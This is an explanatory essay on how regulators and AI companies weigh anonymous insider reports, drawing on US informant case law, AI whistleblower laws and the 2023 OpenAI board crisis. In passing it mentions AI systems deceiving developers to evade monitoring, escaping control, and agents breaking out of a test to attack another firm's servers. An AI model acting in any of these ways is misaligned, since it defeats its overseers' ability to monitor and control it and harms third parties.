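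The problem with the formula remains even after allowing for the chance that a model with an altered score isn't dangerous, or that an inquiry wouldn't prevent the catastrophe. Suppose tampering is 45 per cent likely, one in a thousand models with altered scores would cause the catastrophe, and an inquiry would prevent it half the time. The expected benefit of an inquiry is still $450 million.

A better reply is that staff are limited. If an office receives 200 messages that all allege catastrophe and can investigate only ten, the size of the alleged harm doesn't help it choose, so it has to pick the ones with the best evidence and the best chance that an inquiry would change the outcome. The sum may be a good argument for hiring more investigators, but not for investigating a particular message first.

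If the word "catastrophe" were enough to open an inquiry, people with lesser complaints would start to use it too. Once the word was equally common in true and false reports, its likelihood ratio would be 1, and it would no longer be evidence that a report was true.

The objection is more worrying for sanctions. If missing a guilty manager were a hundred times as bad as punishing an innocent one, the second formula would allow the regulator to punish a manager who was only about 1 per cent likely to be guilty. But an order that keeps the model off the market can prevent the catastrophe whether or not anyone is punished, so the whole catastrophe should not be counted as harm from a missed sanction. Failing to punish the manager mostly weakens deterrence, which is a much smaller loss.

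The objection is partly right. A specific claim about a very large danger deserves an inquiry at a much lower probability than a claim about, say, an expenses form, and it may also justify a brief pause. But a message that reads only "the new model will kill everyone" contains nothing to investigate, however large the harm it predicts.

### How US courts treat anonymous tips

American judges have decided for decades how much police may do on the word of an informant under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. These cases govern police searches and stops, and apply only by analogy to a regulator who asks an AI developer for test records. They are still useful because the judges had to explain what makes an anonymous accusation believable.

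Two decisions, *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964) and *Spinelli v. United States* (1969), produced a two-part test for a tip used to obtain a search warrant. The police had to show how the informant knew what they reported, and that the informant was honest or the information was otherwise reliable. In *Aguilar*, officers had sworn only that a credible person had given them reliable information about heroin in a house, and the court found this inadequate. In *Spinelli*, police had watched a man visit an apartment with two telephones, where an informant claimed he was running illegal gambling. The court found this inadequate too, because the police gave no reason to trust the informant and the tip had too little detail.

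Some lower courts required each of the two parts to be met separately, so an informant's well-proven honesty couldn't make up for a failure to explain how the informant knew. Anonymous tips could rarely pass, because nobody knew whether the people who sent them were honest.

The US Supreme Court abandoned this test in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). In May 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, a suburb of Chicago, received an unsigned letter about a married couple, Sue and Lance Gates. The writer alleged that they made their living selling drugs, and predicted that Sue would drive their car to Florida on 3 May and that Lance would fly down a few days later and drive it back loaded with drugs. A detective found that Lance had booked a flight for 5 May. Federal agents watched him land and go to a motel room registered to Sue. The next morning he drove north with a woman. A judge issued a warrant, and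 the police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

The court was inclined to agree that the letter alone would not have justified the warrant, because nothing in it showed that the writer was honest or how the writer knew. The warrant was justified because the police had also confirmed the travel plans, which few people outside the household would have known. The court told judges to consider all the circumstances together, so that strength on one point could make up for weakness on another, and to ask whether there was "a fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime.

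The police had confirmed only legal acts, a flight to Florida and a drive home, but the court said that innocent acts can become suspicious in light of a tip. The letter was also wrong about Sue, who was supposed to fly back but returned in the car, but the majority did not think informants had to be infallible.

Seven years later, in *Alabama v. White* (1990), the court applied this reasoning to a brief stop, which requires only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than the probable cause needed for a warrant. An anonymous caller told police that Vanessa White would leave a certain apartment building at a particular time in a brown Plymouth station wagon with a broken taillight. The caller said she would drive to Dobey's Motel with about an ounce of cocaine in a brown attaché case. Officers saw a woman leave the building empty-handed, get into the car and take the most direct route towards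 the motel. They stopped her just before she reached it. With her permission, they searched the car and found marijuana in an attaché case. They later found three milligrams of cocaine in her purse.

The court called it a close case but upheld the stop. Anyone passing could have described the car, but the caller had also predicted what White would do, which suggested inside knowledge. Justice Stevens dissented, pointing out that a neighbour with a grudge could predict the same journey without knowing what was in the attaché case, and that White might have worked at the motel.

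In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an anonymous tip that made no predictions did not justify a search. A caller had told Miami-Dade police that a young black man in a plaid shirt was carrying a gun at a particular bus stop. Officers found three young black men there, one in a plaid shirt, and saw nothing suspicious. They searched the one in the plaid shirt and found a gun. The description helped police find the person the caller meant, but a tip has to be reliable "in its assertion of illegality", and the officers had confirmed nothing that showed how the caller could know about a hidden gun. Finding the gun did not make the search lawful, because the court judged the search by what the officers knew beforehand.

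In a brief supporting Florida, the US Department of Justice argued that how serious and immediate a threat is should count as well, and gave the example of a person with a bomb outside a courthouse. The court refused to make an exception for guns. It did not decide whether a report of a bomb would need the same signs of reliability, so it left open how far a very large danger can make up for weak evidence.

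*Navarette v. California* (2014) required the least corroboration. A woman called 911 to report that a silver Ford pickup had run her off a California highway, and she gave its number plate. About eighteen minutes later, an officer passed the truck some nineteen miles further south. He followed it, stopped it, and smelled marijuana. There were 30 pounds of it in the back. Before the stop, the police had confirmed little beyond the truck's description and location. The Supreme Court upheld the stop by five votes to four, finding reasonable suspicion of drunk driving. The majority gave weight to the caller's claim to have experienced the event herself and to her prompt report. They also thought that a liar would hesitate to call 911 because the system can record and trace calls.

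In his dissent in *Navarette v. California*, Scalia (2014) objected that claiming to be an eyewitness doesn't make a person truthful, and that a traceable line deters lies only if callers know that police can trace it. The officers had also followed the truck for five minutes and seen faultless driving, which he considered evidence against the tip. He thought the call justified watching the truck but not stopping it. He also suggested that suspicion of drunk driving would require perhaps "1 in 10 or at least 1 in 20" careless drivers to be drunk, which happens to be close to the thresholds for an inquiry in the invented case.

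In a message about an AI developer, the name of the model or of the head of testing is like the plaid shirt, because the writer can get it right without knowing anything about an altered score. If she correctly predicts that the company will replace its published results table on Friday, that would suggest she has access to the company's plans, since few outsiders could have known. Stevens might have objected that a colleague with a grudge would have the same access. The regulator would still need evidence about the alteration itself, such as the late save.

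The analogy is weakest in how much harm a mistake does. Police who act on a false tip stop and search a person in the street. A regulator who asks several companies for two months of test files makes work for their lawyers, and can reasonably act on less evidence. Dismissing an employee because of a tip is at least as serious as a search. The Fourth Amendment doesn't bind private employers, but that doesn't make the tip more reliable.

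### Reasonable belief and proof

A separate legal test, reasonable belief, determines whether the reporter is protected from retaliation. It concerns what she had grounds to think at the time and does not establish whether she was right.

Laws differ in what they require a whistleblower to believe. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before California enacted its AI safety law, SB 53, compares the bill with an Illinois statute. The bill protected people with "reasonable cause to believe" that they were disclosing a critical risk. The Illinois statute protects employees who have a "good faith belief" that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger. An honest but careless whistleblower might meet the Illinois standard but not the one in the California bill.

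Suppose, in the invented case, that an engineer sees two different scores with no explanation and reports tampering. The head of testing then produces a genuine note recording a marking error. The claim was probably false, but the engineer's belief was reasonable when she reported it, so she should keep her protection. If the law protected only people who turned out to be right, few would report anything before they had proof, which most employees have no power to collect.

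The two questions are easy to confuse. A company may argue that an unproven claim must have been malicious, or a journalist may treat a ruling that a whistleblower was protected as confirmation of what she reported. Official wording can add to the confusion. In 2019, a US inspector general found that a whistleblower's complaint about the president appeared credible. That was a reason to pass the complaint on, but it didn't establish what had happened.

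The reasonable-belief test usually matters to an anonymous reporter only after her employer has identified her. She should therefore keep a private record of what she saw and when, if she can do so lawfully, in case she later has to show that her belief was reasonable.

### Findings and fairness to the accused

At 79 per cent, the invented case is above the "more likely than not" standard for a finding. The regulator should still wait for the company's reply before making one, even if that takes longer, because the reply is one of the best pieces of evidence available. It could lower the probability to 23 per cent if the head of testing has a genuine note of a marking error, or raise it to about 90 per cent if she has none.

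The 79 per cent is the probability that somebody altered the score, not that any particular one of the forty people with access did. The regulator may therefore have nearly enough evidence to fine the company but no case against the head of testing. An unsigned accusation against her would add some evidence, but she could not challenge the accuser's motives.

Courts have taken the problem of anonymous accusers seriously even when the witness had good reason to be afraid. In *Kostovski v. the Netherlands* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a man convicted of bank robbery mainly on statements from two anonymous people. His lawyers could question only one of them, only in writing, and most of their questions went unanswered. The court held that the trial was unfair because a defendant who doesn't know his accuser's identity may be unable to show that the accuser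 is hostile or unreliable.

The same court accepted anonymous witnesses in *Doorson v. the Netherlands* (1996), a drugs case. An investigating judge knew who the witnesses were and questioned them in front of the defendant's lawyer, who could ask them anything that would not reveal their identity. The court added that a conviction should not rest solely or decisively on anonymous statements. It no longer treats this as an absolute rule, but still looks for strong safeguards when such evidence is decisive.

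Losing a job is less serious than going to prison, and the rules for employers are looser. In *Linfood Cash & Carry v. Thomson* (1989), Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a ruling that a company had unfairly dismissed two workers whom an informant had accused of theft. The tribunal still let employers use unnamed informants, but advised them to write down what the informant saw and how well he could see it, consider whether he had a reason to lie, and look for corroboration. It also advised giving the accused the statement, with identifying details removed if necessary.

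These cases involved confidential informants, not anonymous ones. The judge in *Doorson* could assess the witnesses' honesty on the defendant's behalf. Nobody can do that with a truly anonymous message, so it deserves less weight at this stage than the evidence those courts were already reluctant to rely on.

The regulator can instead use the message only as a lead and base its findings on records that the accused can challenge, such as an email in which a manager asks for a lower score. It then doesn't have to mention the message in its reasons. If the search finds the late save but nothing linking it to a particular person, the regulator can still decide whether the company published a false score without deciding who changed it.

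## What AI laws and company policies require of the recipient

Judges have spent decades working out what an anonymous tip can justify, but lawmakers have mostly not addressed that question for AI insiders. Their laws set out who may report, what they must believe, and how their employer may not punish them. Some also set deadlines for an answer. None of the laws in the table specifies how far the recipient should believe a report.

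| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | May the report be anonymous? | What must the reporter believe? | What must the recipient do, and by when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, report inside the company | In force | Yes | In good faith, that the information indicates a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act | Update the reporter monthly and share reports with directors quarterly |
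| SB 53, report to the state Attorney General | In force | The Act sets no rule, but allows use of a state hotline | The same, with reasonable cause | No deadline |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force, and covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Each member state decides whether recipients must accept it | On reasonable grounds, that the information is true | Acknowledge within seven days, follow up diligently, and usually give feedback within three months |
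| EU AI Office's reporting tool | Open since November 2025 | Yes | The same, to gain protection | The directive's deadlines bind national authorities, not the AI Office |
| General whistleblower laws of Illinois and New York | In force | They create no AI channel | That the employer's conduct is a substantial and specific danger, or breaks the law | Nothing beyond the ban on retaliation |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress | It would create no channel | Reasonably, that there is a danger, a violation or a security vulnerability | Nothing beyond the ban on retaliation |

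### What an insider must allege under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must give certain employees a way to report to the company anonymously.

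Among other things, an employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines that as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An earlier draft, which LawAI analysed, set the threshold at 100 victims.

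This is a high bar. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had warned in June 2026 that the company's agents might break out of a test and attack another firm's servers. She would have described the right kind of event, and the agents did attack Hugging Face in July. But she might have struggled to show that a billion dollars of damage was foreseeable.

SB 53 protects employees who report a breach of the Act itself, as well as safety disclosures above the threshold. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises the threshold and says that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above it, but leaves out reports of a breach. A developer breaks the Act if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. A large developer also breaks it by not following its own published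 safety framework, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The second route suits the invented case much better. Large developers have to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. If someone altered the biology score and the company published it, the company may have made a false statement about catastrophic risk. The writer can report that without predicting how many people the model might kill.

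She must be a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the testing team would qualify, but a marketing colleague who heard about the concern secondhand probably would not. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation of the law, including SB 53.

The Act also uses two different tests of belief. An employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that her information shows a danger or a breach, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" to believe it. An honest but careless engineer could therefore send an anonymous message that the company has to handle, yet have no protection if the company identifies her.

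### What the company and the state must do with it

After an anonymous report, a large developer has to send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. In practice, this requires a two-way channel. The developer also has to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A warning sent in early January might not reach the board until the end of March, and the model it concerns could be on sale by then.

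If the reporter accuses an officer or director, the company has no duty to share the report with that person. But this exception doesn't expressly forbid the company to share it, and it doesn't cover managers below that rank, such as a head of testing. It also depends on the reporter naming the person. If an engineer writes only that "an executive" ordered the change, that executive may receive her report along with the rest of the board.

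SB 53 requires a "reasonable" process but does not specify who investigates, how independent that person must be, or when the investigation must end. A company could comply by telling the reporter every month that the investigation is continuing.

The state has even more freedom, because SB 53 sets no deadline for the Attorney General to act on an employee's report. California's Office of Emergency Services also takes reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and the public. It must review those from developers, but "may" review those from the public. This is the closest the California Legislature came to ranking sources, and the distinction depends on who sent the report, regardless of its evidence.

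Other parts of the Act could help officials check an anonymous claim. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of the conduct that Axios's unnamed sources described might qualify. If an insider alleged such an incident, officials could look for the company's own report of it. A matching report would strongly corroborate her claim, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence against it, because the company might have broken the law by not filing.

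Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries help in assessing concerns about unreleased models, which the public can't test. The office and the Attorney General may pass insiders' reports and incident reports to other state agencies, so officials could compare what an employee wrote with what the company had told the state.

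The California Act specifies how strong the evidence must be when an employee sues over retaliation, but not how strong it must be for the safety claim she reported. In a retaliation suit, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

California has not yet published figures on how many insiders have reported concerns. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on the employee reports the office has reviewed. This won't necessarily cover reports the office received but did not review, and companies don't have to say how many reports their internal channels received. The first yearly report may therefore show how much insiders use the state's channel without showing what share of their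 reports were substantiated.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive and the AI Office

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets requirements for member states' whistleblower laws but lets each state decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. An anonymous report about a breach of the AI Act may therefore create a duty to follow up in one country but not in another.

The directive is clearer about anonymous reporters who are later identified and suffer retaliation. They have the same protection as people who signed their reports, provided they meet the other conditions. They must have had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it, and it must concern a breach of the EU laws the directive covers, which have included the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

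The EU test is in one way narrower than California's, because a danger that breaks no rule does not qualify. But the EU test sets no minimum number of deaths. The AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so altering a dangerous-capability test would probably count as a breach.

A company or national authority that receives a report under the directive normally has seven days to acknowledge it. The recipient must follow up diligently and give feedback within three months, which an authority can extend to six in justified cases. Follow-up means assessing whether the allegations are accurate and, where relevant, dealing with the breach, and it can include closing the case. The directive doesn't set out a method for assessing the allegations.

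The AI Office accepts anonymous reports through its own tool. Someone who uses it to report a breach has the same protection as someone who reports to a national authority, but the directive's timetable does not bind the AI Office. Member states send the European Commission yearly statistics on reports and investigations, if they have them. The directive has covered the AI Act only since August, so the statistics could not cover a full year of AI reports before the end of July 2027.

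### Illinois and New York

Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulate the developers of the most advanced models. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, writes that a ban on state rules about published safety plans, independent evaluations and incident reports would undo most of the Illinois and New York laws, as well as California's. Such rules help the recipient of an anonymous report because they create documents to check it against. They also make it more likely that the reported conduct is illegal.

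An insider in either state can also rely on that state's general whistleblower law. According to Sayidali and colleagues, New York is the only state whose law protects private-sector workers who report something other than a legal violation. LawAI also counts Illinois, because its good-faith danger test applies to employees in every industry. Neither law requires the recipient to investigate the report.

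### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Republican Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security from AI, even if nobody has broken the law. It would also protect those who report security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a company's models. Federal employees are already protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger", and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe before these employees may speak. The engineer who foresaw an attack like the one on Hugging Face would be more likely to be protected under this test than under SB 53's danger test.

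The bill would protect reports made to the government or within the company. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that it would not cover disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, and probably would not cover reports of highly speculative future harms. The bill would therefore not protect the people who spoke to Axios for doing so. A contract could not waive the rights the bill creates.

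The federal bill would require even less of the recipient than SB 53 does. Bullock and Arnold count it as an advantage that the bill imposes "no affirmative obligations" on companies, because that makes it cheap to comply with and easier to pass. But a company could leave an anonymous message unread and still comply, as long as it didn't punish the author. LawAI had recommended that any federal law include a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or an office with experience handling sensitive AI information. Such an office would be more likely than a general complaints desk to tell a routine correction from a falsified test.

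Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the yearly defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to speed his own bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

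### Whether federal law would displace the state rules

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. By the end of November 2026, federal law had not done so. The main attempts so far have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

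Several proposals in Congress could change this. The broadest was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI, but it also included whistleblower protections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The two then split the draft into smaller bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which contains safety rules for the most advanced models. Trahan's office said the act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

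The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Whistleblowing isn't one of those areas, and the bill would preserve laws that apply to everyone, so the general Illinois and New York statutes look fairly safe. SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive too. But part of that ban protects people who report a breach of SB 53's own rules on safety frameworks and public statements. If federal law displaced those rules, insiders would lose the protection that is easier to qualify for, and SB 53 would cover them only for reports of a catastrophic danger.

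On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would displace only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that she may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes this milder version more likely. It could be hard to decide whether a law like SB 53 is "weaker", because it is strict about what companies publish but lenient about how they investigate.

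In September, Senate negotiators discussed a separate measure that would block states from enforcing laws on certain AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). President Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new AI rules. Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill that would broadly limit state law. Wiblin, who attacks the draft, reports that the company has promised to rewrite those limits.

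### What the developers have published

A law can require a company to have a reporting channel without requiring it to describe that channel to outsiders. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a page by AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish these policies. The page also gives companies' scores from the AI Safety Index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. One criterion in the index is whether a company states that secrecy and non-disparagement agreements can't block safety reports.

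| Developer | Full policy public in January 2026 | Score for that statement, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 |
| Anthropic | No, but it had shared details and promised to publish | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 7 (for Google) |
| Meta | No | 0 |
| xAI | No | 0 |
| Microsoft | No | AIWI gives no score |

Some of these companies may have published more since January. The scores measure how clearly a company has promised not to silence people, so Anthropic's 10 doesn't show how well it investigates their reports.

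OpenAI's staff can report anonymously through its Integrity Line, which opened in April 2024. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a revised policy and said that its Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of possible legal or policy violations (OpenAI, 2026). "Certain issues" may also go to the board's audit committee. OpenAI did not promise in the announcement to publish outcomes.

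None of those teams is clearly independent of the executives whom an insider might accuse. AIWI found it unclear how separate the channel is from OpenAI's lawyers, human resources staff and executives. The security team's role is especially awkward because OpenAI's security staff also ran the leak inquiry that ended in three researchers' dismissal in October. There may be good reasons to involve them, such as when an insider reports that someone could steal a model.

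For the other five companies, AIWI's finding meant that an outsider in January could not consult a full policy to learn who reads an anonymous safety report, whether that person is independent or what happens to the results. Because Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are listed on US stock exchanges, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires their audit committees, whose members must be independent directors, to set up a procedure for anonymous employee complaints about accounting and auditing. SB 53 gives employees who suspect a false safety test a slower and weaker version of this route to independent directors.

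### Discretion or written criteria

Broadly, these laws protect the reporter and let the recipient decide how much weight to give her report. Only some require follow-up. The EU directive firmly requires it, except for anonymous reports in countries that don't require follow-up on those. SB 53 loosely requires it within large developers. The federal bill and the general state laws don't require it.

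There are good reasons to leave the weight unspecified. A fixed rule works badly in unusual cases. If the law required recipients to disregard unsigned hearsay, they would have to ignore a secondhand message even if it contained the original test score. The US Supreme Court abandoned its rigid test for informants' tips in *Illinois v. Gates* for a similar reason. There is also little data to base a rule on.

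People can also exploit a published rule. In the invented case, a firsthand message raised the probability of tampering to 82 per cent because false firsthand messages accounted for only 0.2 points of the 2 per cent chance of a false message. Suppose the regulator announced that it would investigate only firsthand claims, and half of the people who would have sent a false secondhand story claimed instead to have seen the change. The chance of a false firsthand message would rise from 0.2 to 1.1 per cent. If truthful people still described their knowledge accurately, a firsthand message would then raise the probability of tampering to only 45 per cent.

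The main argument for written criteria is that the recipient may have a personal interest in dismissing a concern. The auditors in Guthrie and her co-authors' experiment discounted an allegation that reflected badly on their own work, and a head of testing with complete discretion could do the same. If she doesn't have to record her reasons, the board can't tell later whether she had any. Criteria would also help the reporter, who may not realise that naming the test and explaining how she learned of the change matter more than saying how alarmed she is.

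Lawmakers could require recipients to answer set questions without telling them what weight to give the answers. For each anonymous report, the recipient would record how the author claims to know, which records somebody checked, whether the person who decided had a stake in the result, and why the case was closed. This requirement would be harder to exploit than a rule that accepts only certain kinds of report, and recipients could still take an odd but convincing message seriously. It would fit SB 53 fairly easily, since large developers already have to update the author monthly and directors quarterly on their progress.

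The main drawback is paperwork, and a company that wanted to suppress a report could answer carelessly. Even a careless record, though, would give a later investigator something to compare with the logs. A written record of the author's access could also help her employer identify her if too many people read it, so only the few people handling the case should see the full version.

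## How companies have handled unnamed insiders

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, after two of his senior colleagues secretly complained about him. No law specified how far the directors should believe those colleagues, and the directors got little credit for believing them. Altman returned five days after his removal, and all but one of the directors soon left.

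The complaints were confidential, not anonymous. The directors knew who had made them, but Altman, the staff and the public did not.

### Sutskever's memo

Ilya Sutskever was one of OpenAI's founders, its chief scientist and a member of its board. In a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) on 1 October 2025, he said that for at least a year he had considered removing Sam Altman, the chief executive, and that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

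In 2023 Ilya Sutskever took his concerns to OpenAI's three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They asked him for supporting screenshots, and he prepared a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Sam Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to shut the discussions down. He also sent the board a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman. Musk's lawyers had not seen that second memo at the time of the deposition.

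Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had witnessed some of what he described, but he relied on her for much of the rest.

| Allegation in the memo | How Sutskever knew | Who else could have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, a start-up investor, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati told him what another executive, Brad Lightcap, had told her | Lightcap; Sutskever did not ask him |
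| Altman lied to Murati about what the lawyer Jason Kwon thought of a safety review | Murati's account and screenshots | Kwon; Sutskever did not ask him |
| Altman subtly retaliated after Murati gave him feedback | Screenshots from Murati | Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings; Sutskever did not ask her |
| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how the company would be run | He was there for his half of it | Jakub |

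The Y Combinator story had passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever to the directors. If each of the three retellings had a 90 per cent chance of being accurate, there would be about a 73 per cent chance that the directors heard what Lightcap had said, though it would still be unclear how he knew it.

The allegation about Kwon, which is the closest to AI safety, concerned the release of GPT-4 Turbo and whether the model had to go through an internal review body called the DSB. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the model went through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to, though he had thought he knew at the time.

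When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" Murati. He now thought secondhand knowledge could be very useful, but only as "an invitation for further investigation". He admitted that his method was poor but didn't take the accusations back, and he said he hadn't since learned any facts that changed his view.

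He had some reason to favor OpenAI, since he still held a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. But the admissions embarrassed him too, and Lightcap, Kwon or Yoon could have contradicted him if he had actually called them. The transcript later became public, The Information reported.

### What the directors checked

The directors relied on evidence beyond the memo. In 2026 video testimony reported by Fortune (2026), Toner said Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision. TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*, reports that Murati told the board about years of dysfunction under Altman. She had firsthand knowledge of her own dealings with him, so speaking to her gave the directors a check on what Sutskever had written.

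According to the same summary, directors discovered that Altman had misrepresented safety approvals for enhancements to GPT-4 and had not told them about a test that Microsoft ran in India. If so, they had some evidence about safety besides Sutskever's word. But a summary of someone else's reporting is weak evidence, and this one doesn't include how the directors found out.

OpenAI's directors could also draw on their own experience. Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said in 2024 that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board (Fortune, 2024). According to Transformer, the alleged lie was that McCauley wanted Toner gone. The directors could check this by asking McCauley, without exposing anyone, and it may be the best-checked claim they had.

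It also gave Toner a personal stake in the outcome. Sutskever testified that he had found the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member to publish, and that he had once supported removing her. Altman could have had a fair reason to want her off the board and still have misrepresented McCauley's opinion to get her removed.

Nobody has shown that the directors made the other checks available to them. In his memo, Sutskever suggested that they talk to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and named a third, Peter Welinder, as a witness. He did not know whether anyone had followed up the suggestions and did not recall any discussion of it.

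Some of these conversations would have been risky. Few people can have known what Altman told Murati about Kwon's opinion, so a question to Kwon might have let Altman identify her as the source. But the directors could have asked for the safety-review records of every model released that year. Those records would have settled whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, and a board can ask for them without giving a reason.

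### A removal with almost no explanation

On 16 November 2023 Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed the decision to remove Altman, according to The Verge Today (2026). Brockman later posted that the board had summoned Altman to a video meeting at noon on 17 November (Fortune, 2023). The directors told the public that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. They made Murati, one of the main sources of the complaint, interim chief executive, so she had to lead staff who did not know her part in it.

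The directors probably said so little partly to protect her. Any account with dates and conversations would have pointed to the few people involved. The directors may also have feared a lawsuit, and they could hardly publish stories that nobody had checked. None of these reasons applied to the alleged lie about McCauley, which the directors could have described from their own knowledge.

The silence weakened the board's position. By 20 November, more than 500 of OpenAI's 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned, according to Fortune (2023). The share eventually reached about 95 per cent. Sutskever also signed the letter and publicly regretted his part in the removal. He later testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

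Those signatures are poor evidence about whether Altman had misled anyone, because most of the signatories can't have seen the memo and many stood to lose money if the company collapsed. The signatures do suggest that a board should find out how much people trust it before asking them to accept a serious decision without explanation. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience.

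### The unsigned letter of 21 November

On the day OpenAI announced Altman's return, an anonymous letter to the board signed "Concerned Former OpenAI Employees" spread online. Gizmodo printed it in full, but found no evidence that it was real and warned that it might be a hoax.

The authors claimed to have witnessed "a disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation" by Altman and Brockman. They alleged that Altman made researchers delay reporting progress on secret projects, had staff investigate employees, including Sutskever, without their managers' knowledge, and used the nonprofit's resources for personal ends. They accused Brockman of using discriminatory language about a colleague who later lost their job. They also said Lightcap had promised to publish documents about the limits on investors' profits and had not done so.

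Elon Musk shared a link to the letter and wrote that the concerns seemed "worth investigating". Musk had co-founded OpenAI, fallen out with Altman and just launched a competing chatbot, so his interest is weak evidence that the letter was true. It had first appeared as a link on the forum Hacker News. Someone then copied it to the code-sharing site GitHub and later told Gizmodo that they had no idea whether it was authentic. They said the authors had thanked them, but the thanks could have come from anyone claiming to have written the letter.

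The letter's timing made it weaker evidence than its tone suggests. The board had publicly accused Altman of a lack of candour four days earlier, so anyone with a grudge or a wish to make mischief could have written a letter to match. The details deserve more weight. The letter said that some dismissals came just before Thanksgiving 2019 and that about half of the staff left between January 2018 and July 2020. OpenAI could have quickly checked both claims against its personnel records. Even if they were accurate, a former employee could know when the dismissals happened and still be wrong about the reasons.

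The authors asked the board to extend its planned investigation back to August 2018, invite private statements from former employees and protect the people who came forward. These requests were sensible regardless of who made them. The authors also invited other former employees to write to an anonymous email address, and "personally" guaranteed confidentiality. That guarantee was unreliable because former employees couldn't tell who was behind it, and a hoaxer, a journalist or the employer could have been reading the replies.

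No one has publicly confirmed the letter's allegations. OpenAI did not mention the letter in its published summary of the later inquiry, so outsiders can't tell whether the investigators looked into it.

### The WilmerHale review

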